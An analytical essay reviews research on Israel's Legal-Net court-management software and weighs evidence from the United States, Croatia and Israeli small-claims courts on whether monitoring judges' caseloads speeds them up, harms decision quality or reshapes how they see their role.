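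Iceland's court administration has the clearest example of a system for managing institutions. It uses an Excel model to work out how many judges and assistants each of eight district courts needs, and does not measure individual judges. The system in England and Wales covers only court staff. It times more than a hundred of their tasks, including fixing a trial date, which takes an average of 25.87 minutes. The software at Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is closer to Legal-Net. It shows the workload of each judge and clerk and sends an alert when a case has been inactive or open for too long.

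Legal-Net would count as a hybrid, like the systems in Italy and Slovenia, because managers can use it to follow both courts and individual judges. Individual targets based on case weights would bring it closer to Croatia's system. A Croatian civil judge in a municipal court has to resolve 220 family disputes a year, or 200 labor disputes, or 500 payment orders, or a mixture that adds up to 100 percent of the quota. Falling short can lead to disciplinary proceedings, and exceeding the quota can help a judge's career. CEPEJ reports that judges may pick the easiest cases to reach their targets. Many Croatian judges complain that some targets are easy and others almost impossible. Their complaint is hard to check because hardly any judge hears only one type of case.

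## What monitoring does to judges: the claims and the evidence

Legal-Net lets judges compare their open cases with those of other judges in the same court, and lets the court president compare the judges. Reichman and colleagues argue that this pushes judges toward the same pace, whatever their cases need.

Some of that pressure is welcome. A judge who procrastinates may hear about it from a senior judge, an administrator or a colleague, and litigants may try to discredit her in public. Reichman and colleagues worry more about an efficient judge who wants, say, six more weeks to think about a hard case. Legal-Net records the delay, but it doesn't measure whether the extra time improved her judgment or whether the parties felt they had a fair hearing.

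The judge can improve her figures by pressing the parties to settle, even if she doubts that a settlement is the best way to end their dispute. She can also refuse a witness she would otherwise have heard. A plaintiff who might have won the full claim could then receive half of it, even though nobody told the judge who should win.

Reichman and colleagues make these claims cautiously. They write that judges "may" push parties to settle, which they call "not inconceivable". Their firmest claim is that a judge would at least face pressure to show she is productive, but they report no instance of a judge giving in to it. They interviewed mostly people who had managed the courts or designed the software, and they do not compare settlements, hearings or appeals before and after Legal-Net.

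Jordan Singer's 2020 Jotwell review of the article reports as fact that the software made Israeli judges feel they had to clear their open cases fast, and that case management became more efficient. Reichman, Sagy and Balaban measured neither effect and mainly gave reasons to expect them.

Even a rise in settlements would be hard to blame on Legal-Net. In 2001 and 2003, before Okon had begun any design work, Israeli newspapers were already covering the pressure on parties to settle. *Courts As Organizations*, a study of how Israeli judges oversee class action settlements, describes fast-track procedures and encouragement to settle as the norm in a much wider movement for efficiency.

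Comparison can also strengthen a judge's position with her managers. If she can see that her list is longer than her colleagues', she can challenge how her court president allocates cases. Reichman and colleagues think this "democratizing" effect might eventually weaken the hierarchy. But they doubt that ordinary judges know how to get complex information out of the system, and the Administration of Courts has since limited what judges can see of one another's work.

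Orna Rabinovich-Einy, whose 2008 article was the earlier study of Legal-Net, took a more favorable view. Reichman and colleagues report that she welcomed a system that could learn from its own data because it would make the courts more effective, and that she thought greater efficiency could improve access to justice. Her point is serious, because a plaintiff who waits five years for a hearing also receives little individual care. But she wrote while the courts were still introducing the system, so her view was also largely a prediction.

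### The American six-month list

The best evidence on whether publicity alone can change how tenured judges work comes from the United States, where federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries. Under the Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990, the courts publish a list twice a year of each judge's civil cases pending for more than three years and motions pending for more than six months. The law sets no penalty for appearing on the list. U.S. Courts' *Report on Civil Cases Pending More Than Three Years* (2025) gives national totals of 86,778 such cases and 9,345 motions as of September 30, 2025, along with figures for each judge by name.

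Reichman and colleagues mention the list in a footnote. They quote Singer and federal judge William Young, who wrote that the number of motions decided rises enormously in the two weeks before each deadline. The increase shows that judges notice the list, but a judge who decides a motion in late March may only have moved it from early March.

De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman (2020), in *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, found the same rush in the record of all federal civil cases from 1980 to 2017. To find out whether the list also saved time, they used a quirk in its rules. Because judges get a 30-day grace period on motions, a judge had until March 31, 2012 to keep a motion filed on August 29, 2011 off the list, but until September 30 for one filed two days later. Motions filed so close together should be much alike except for the deadline.

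They applied this comparison to a sample of motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. The earlier deadline shortened the average wait by ten to thirty days but lengthened it for some motions. Suja Thomas, who reviewed a 2018 draft of the study for Jotwell, explains that a judge who had missed the March deadline had little reason to hurry before September. The three-year limit did not make whole cases close faster, probably because judges already finished most of them in time.

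The evidence on quality was weaker. According to Thomas, the draft reported that appeals courts were 40 percent more likely to send back cases closed in the weeks of the list. But judges choose which cases to close in those weeks, so the difference may come partly from the cases rather than from haste. In the published version, De Figueiredo and colleagues call their evidence of errors only suggestive.

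Petkun (2026), in *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance*, mostly avoids this problem by comparing motions filed at different times, since judges do not control when lawyers file. Judges resolved the motions most exposed to the list about 14 percent faster than the least exposed. Later delays offset part of the gain, and Petkun estimates that the list reduces the overall time by only about 4 percent. Appeals courts were also more likely to reverse decisions on the more exposed motions.

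The appendix to an earlier version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance* (2025), covers motions for summary judgment filed from 2005 to 2014, including tens of thousands filed close to the cutoff dates. Judges with six extra months took about 0.8 months longer to rule, against an average of 5.4 months. They granted about the same share of motions, but appeals courts upheld their decisions three or four percentage points more often. The difference in speed remains however narrowly one draws the comparison, but the difference on appeal is less certain because it is no longer statistically significant among motions filed within a week or two of the cutoff.

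These results support the first part of the conformity argument quite well. Even judges who are hard to remove from office work faster when others can see that they are late, and they may make more mistakes. It is less certain how far this applies to Israel. The American list is public and has two fixed dates a year, while most of the detail in Legal-Net stays inside the courts and managers can look at it on any day. Checks that can come at any time might spread the pressure out and prevent a rush before a deadline.

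The pressure could also be stronger in Israel, because the people who look at the figures influence judges' careers. American appeals judges with a realistic chance of a Supreme Court seat rule for the federal government more often while a seat is vacant, but the rulings of judges without such prospects do not change. An Israeli magistrate who hopes to reach a district court has a similar reason to care what the Chief Justice thinks of her.

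### Monthly checks in Croatia

Croatia combines digital records of each judge's work with the annual quotas that CEPEJ describes. Court presidents check each judge's progress every month. In *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, Chen and Nagarathinam analyzed 4.1 million civil and commercial suits that Croatian courts decided between 2010 and 2016. On the last day of a typical month, the courts closed about twice as many cases as on an average day.

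Judges issued these late decisions sooner after the final hearing, and the parties appealed them about 9 percent more often, an increase of roughly 0.4 percentage points over the usual appeal rate of about 4.3 percent. Chen and Nagarathinam conclude that judges were rushing. They argue that a judge who needs to improve her count would save up easy cases, which should lead to fewer appeals.

Another possible explanation is that judges finish more contested judgments at the end of the month. Appeals would then rise even if the judgments were just as good, because parties seldom appeal a settlement they have agreed to. The controls that Chen and Nagarathinam list do not include the type of decision. The study also finds that defendant companies earned about a third less after a month-end ruling. It is hard to believe that a few days' haste could do so much damage, which makes it more likely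 that the month-end cases differed from the others in some way the researchers did not capture.

The Croatian evidence is more relevant to what the Administration's planned work targets might do in Israel than to how Legal-Net has worked so far.

### What judges do with more time

Engel and Weinshall's (2020) study of Israeli small claims, *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, comes closer to showing what is lost when judges hurry. It used a pilot program of evening hearings. In 2012 the courts appointed six senior registrars, who also decide cases, to two of the six magistrate court districts. They based the choice of districts on the location of the court buildings, not on the judges' performance. The civil caseload per judge fell by about 14 percent in those two districts, with no similar drop in the other four.

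Engel and Weinshall randomly sampled 2,085 small claims from all six districts, before and after the change. Small claims suit this comparison because courts distribute them among judges at random and the parties have no lawyers. The districts had looked much alike before 2012. Afterwards, judges in the two districts with lighter loads heard witnesses more often, decided more cases on the merits and wrote fuller opinions. Plaintiffs there became at least 18 percent more likely to win everything they had asked for.

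So a modest change in workload altered who won. Reichman and colleagues fear a similar effect in the opposite direction, that a judge short of time will cut procedure and a litigant will lose as a result. But the judges in this study had fewer cases, and the courts monitored them as before. The study shows that time matters, but it didn't test whether a flag in Legal-Net makes a judge feel she has less of it. Small claims are also simple disputes, and a judge might respond differently in a long commercial trial.

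In *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, Ash and MacLeod (2014) found something similar in American state supreme courts. When judges had less time pressure, they wrote better-researched opinions, which later judges cited more often. Ash and MacLeod take this as a sign that judges want to do good work and prefer quality to quantity. If that is right, it weakens the case for watching judges closely to make them work harder.

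Engel and Weinshall's results also help explain an older finding about Israel. In 2004 Beenstock and Haitovsky concluded that Israeli judges completed more cases when they had heavier caseloads, so appointing more judges did not raise the courts' total output. In the two districts in 2012, judges with lighter loads put at least some of the freed time into their remaining cases rather than simply working less. A manager who looked only at the number of closed cases would see no benefit from the new registrars, although litigants had received more careful hearings.

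*Too Few Judges?* (2017) identifies the shortage of judges as the main cause of delay in Israeli courts and traces the shortage back to the early days of the state. The other causes it identifies are inefficient management, the growing number of lawyers and Israelis' readiness to go to court. If this is right, software such as Legal-Net could help with only part of the problem. Appointing more judges is difficult while the Minister of Justice boycotts the President of the Supreme Court, since both sit on the committee that selects judges.

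### From retail to wholesale

Reichman and colleagues' largest claim is that Legal-Net changed what judges think their job is. In what the researchers call "retail" justice, a judge gives her full attention to the case in front of her and expects to be valued for the quality of her judgments. In "wholesale" justice, she works at one point on a production line, and the courts do well if they apply the law smoothly to many cases without too many "rejects".

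Reichman, Sagy and Balaban trace the change to business process management. To use it, Okon had to describe a lawsuit as a production process, and the software brought manufacturing vocabulary into the courts. Legal-Net also gives judges templates for decisions in routine cases.

The litigant's position also changes. If access to a court is an individual right, a judge should give each case the time it needs, but if judging is a public service with a limited budget, an extra day for one plaintiff is a day that someone else has to wait. Reichman and colleagues suspect that Barak's and Okon's values had already prepared the way for this shift. Those values, accountability and the rational use of resources, are easy to defend in a court, but they also suit a view of judging as one more government service.

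Reichman, Sagy and Balaban are more certain of the change in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that judges' view of their function "was transformed", but elsewhere they write that Legal-Net "conceivably" or "arguably" brought about the change. They accept that judges still care about individual cases and that managers also put pressure on procedure in earlier times. Tzeltner was complaining about mass production in 1966, and Agmon-Gonen published her warning before Legal-Net was in use. Nobody asked a good number of ordinary judges about their work before and after the software arrived, which would have been necessary to show that it changed how judges thought.

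The article reports that in early 2005 the design team presented the system at courts in a series of "road shows", hoping to collect comments and head off opposition. The team expected trouble from older judges who were not used to computers, but younger judges were hostile too. Few of them had taken an active part in the design, and rumors spread that the system would upend the way courts ran. The money for training judges ran out quickly. The Israel Bar Association's computing committee had been very pleased with the plans in 2005, but in 2008 the association was advising its members not to use the system.

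Open opposition faded once the Administration had fixed bugs and made changes that judges asked for, but old habits persisted. Fewer than a sixth of judges worked only on screen. The others printed copies, each nicknamed the "Ezroni file", from the Hebrew word for help. The courts used more printers and toner than before, and many lawyers submitted documents on paper as well as electronically to be safe.

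Reichman and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some of this resistance came from discomfort with the new judicial role. They also give a simpler reason: long documents are easier to read on paper, so a judge who prints an expert's report is not necessarily uncomfortable with that role.

The Supreme Court had introduced its own computer system with little trouble. That system does not show justices all of each other's pending cases or require them to write their judgments in it. Judges elsewhere may therefore have objected less to computers than to being visible. But the Supreme Court is a single court with a handful of justices, and its registrar supported the change, so there are other reasons it went smoothly.

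If discomfort with the new role did cause the resistance, the resistance counts partly against the claim that judges adopted that role, because people who resist becoming part of a production line do not yet see themselves as part of one. Judges may have come to see themselves that way later, as the system became normal and new judges joined who had never worked without it, but the interviews ended in 2016 and did not follow judges over time.

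Reichman and colleagues concede that the new role may be an improvement, depending on what one thinks judges are for. Engel and Weinshall describe the same disagreement among scholars of court caseloads. Some regard courts as a unique democratic institution that does not deal in a commodity, while others see them as a service that delivers justice much as hospitals deliver health care. A judge can attend to the case at hand while keeping in mind the others waiting, as a good doctor does with patients. Reichman and colleagues object more specifically that nobody chose the change. Okon's team wanted transparency and better management, but the software also introduced a new idea of judging.

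### Profiles of judges

Reichman and colleagues also worry that Legal-Net's data will allow people to profile how individual judges decide, including how likely each is to accept a particular procedural move, and that somebody will use the profiles to manipulate cases. A lawyer who knows that a judge nearly always grants a first postponement can plan around it. A court president with the same information could steer a case toward a judge likely to handle it a certain way, although automatic allocation makes this harder. Reichman and colleagues give no example of a lawyer or court president doing this.

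Outsiders can build such profiles from published judgments without access to Legal-Net. In Australia, a litigant argued that a judge's record of rejecting nearly all the migration cases before him made him appear biased. In 2016 the appeal court held that the figures were not enough to show this without an analysis of the cases, since the judge might have had a run of weak claims.

France went much further in 2019 and made this kind of analysis a crime. Its law forbids anyone to reuse judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they work, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. This protects judges from companies that sell predictions to lawyers, but it also stops researchers from checking whether one judge treats a group of litigants worse than her colleagues do. The ban deals with the reuse of published decisions, so it does little about the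 danger that most concerns Reichman and colleagues, which comes from court managers, who have far better data. Israel's Supreme Court did nearly the opposite in the *TheMarker* case by letting the public have raw caseload figures with judges' names attached.

Reichman and colleagues propose that judges need "some social space" to deliberate without constant monitoring. They do not call this privacy, because it is unclear whether judges can expect privacy when doing their public work. They also do not explain what the space would look like in practice. It would be hard to create in Legal-Net as it stands, since judges have to write even their drafts there.

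Giving judges more protection from scrutiny calls for caution. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, informal practices within the judiciary already weaken the formal means of holding judges to account, possibly harming democratic principles. A judge who has kept a family waiting two years for a judgment should not be able to use her need to deliberate as an excuse.

There are less intrusive ways to measure pace. Thomas reports that De Figueiredo and colleagues suggested publishing the average or median time that judges take, which would give a judge less reason to rush a motion to meet a deadline. Chen and Nagarathinam recommend judging output over a rolling period and weighing reversals on appeal against speed. In Legal-Net, a court president could look at a judge's figures for the past year and ask about a case only if it has been long delayed. The judge would still have to explain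 herself eventually, but she could take another week over a hard judgment without triggering an alert.
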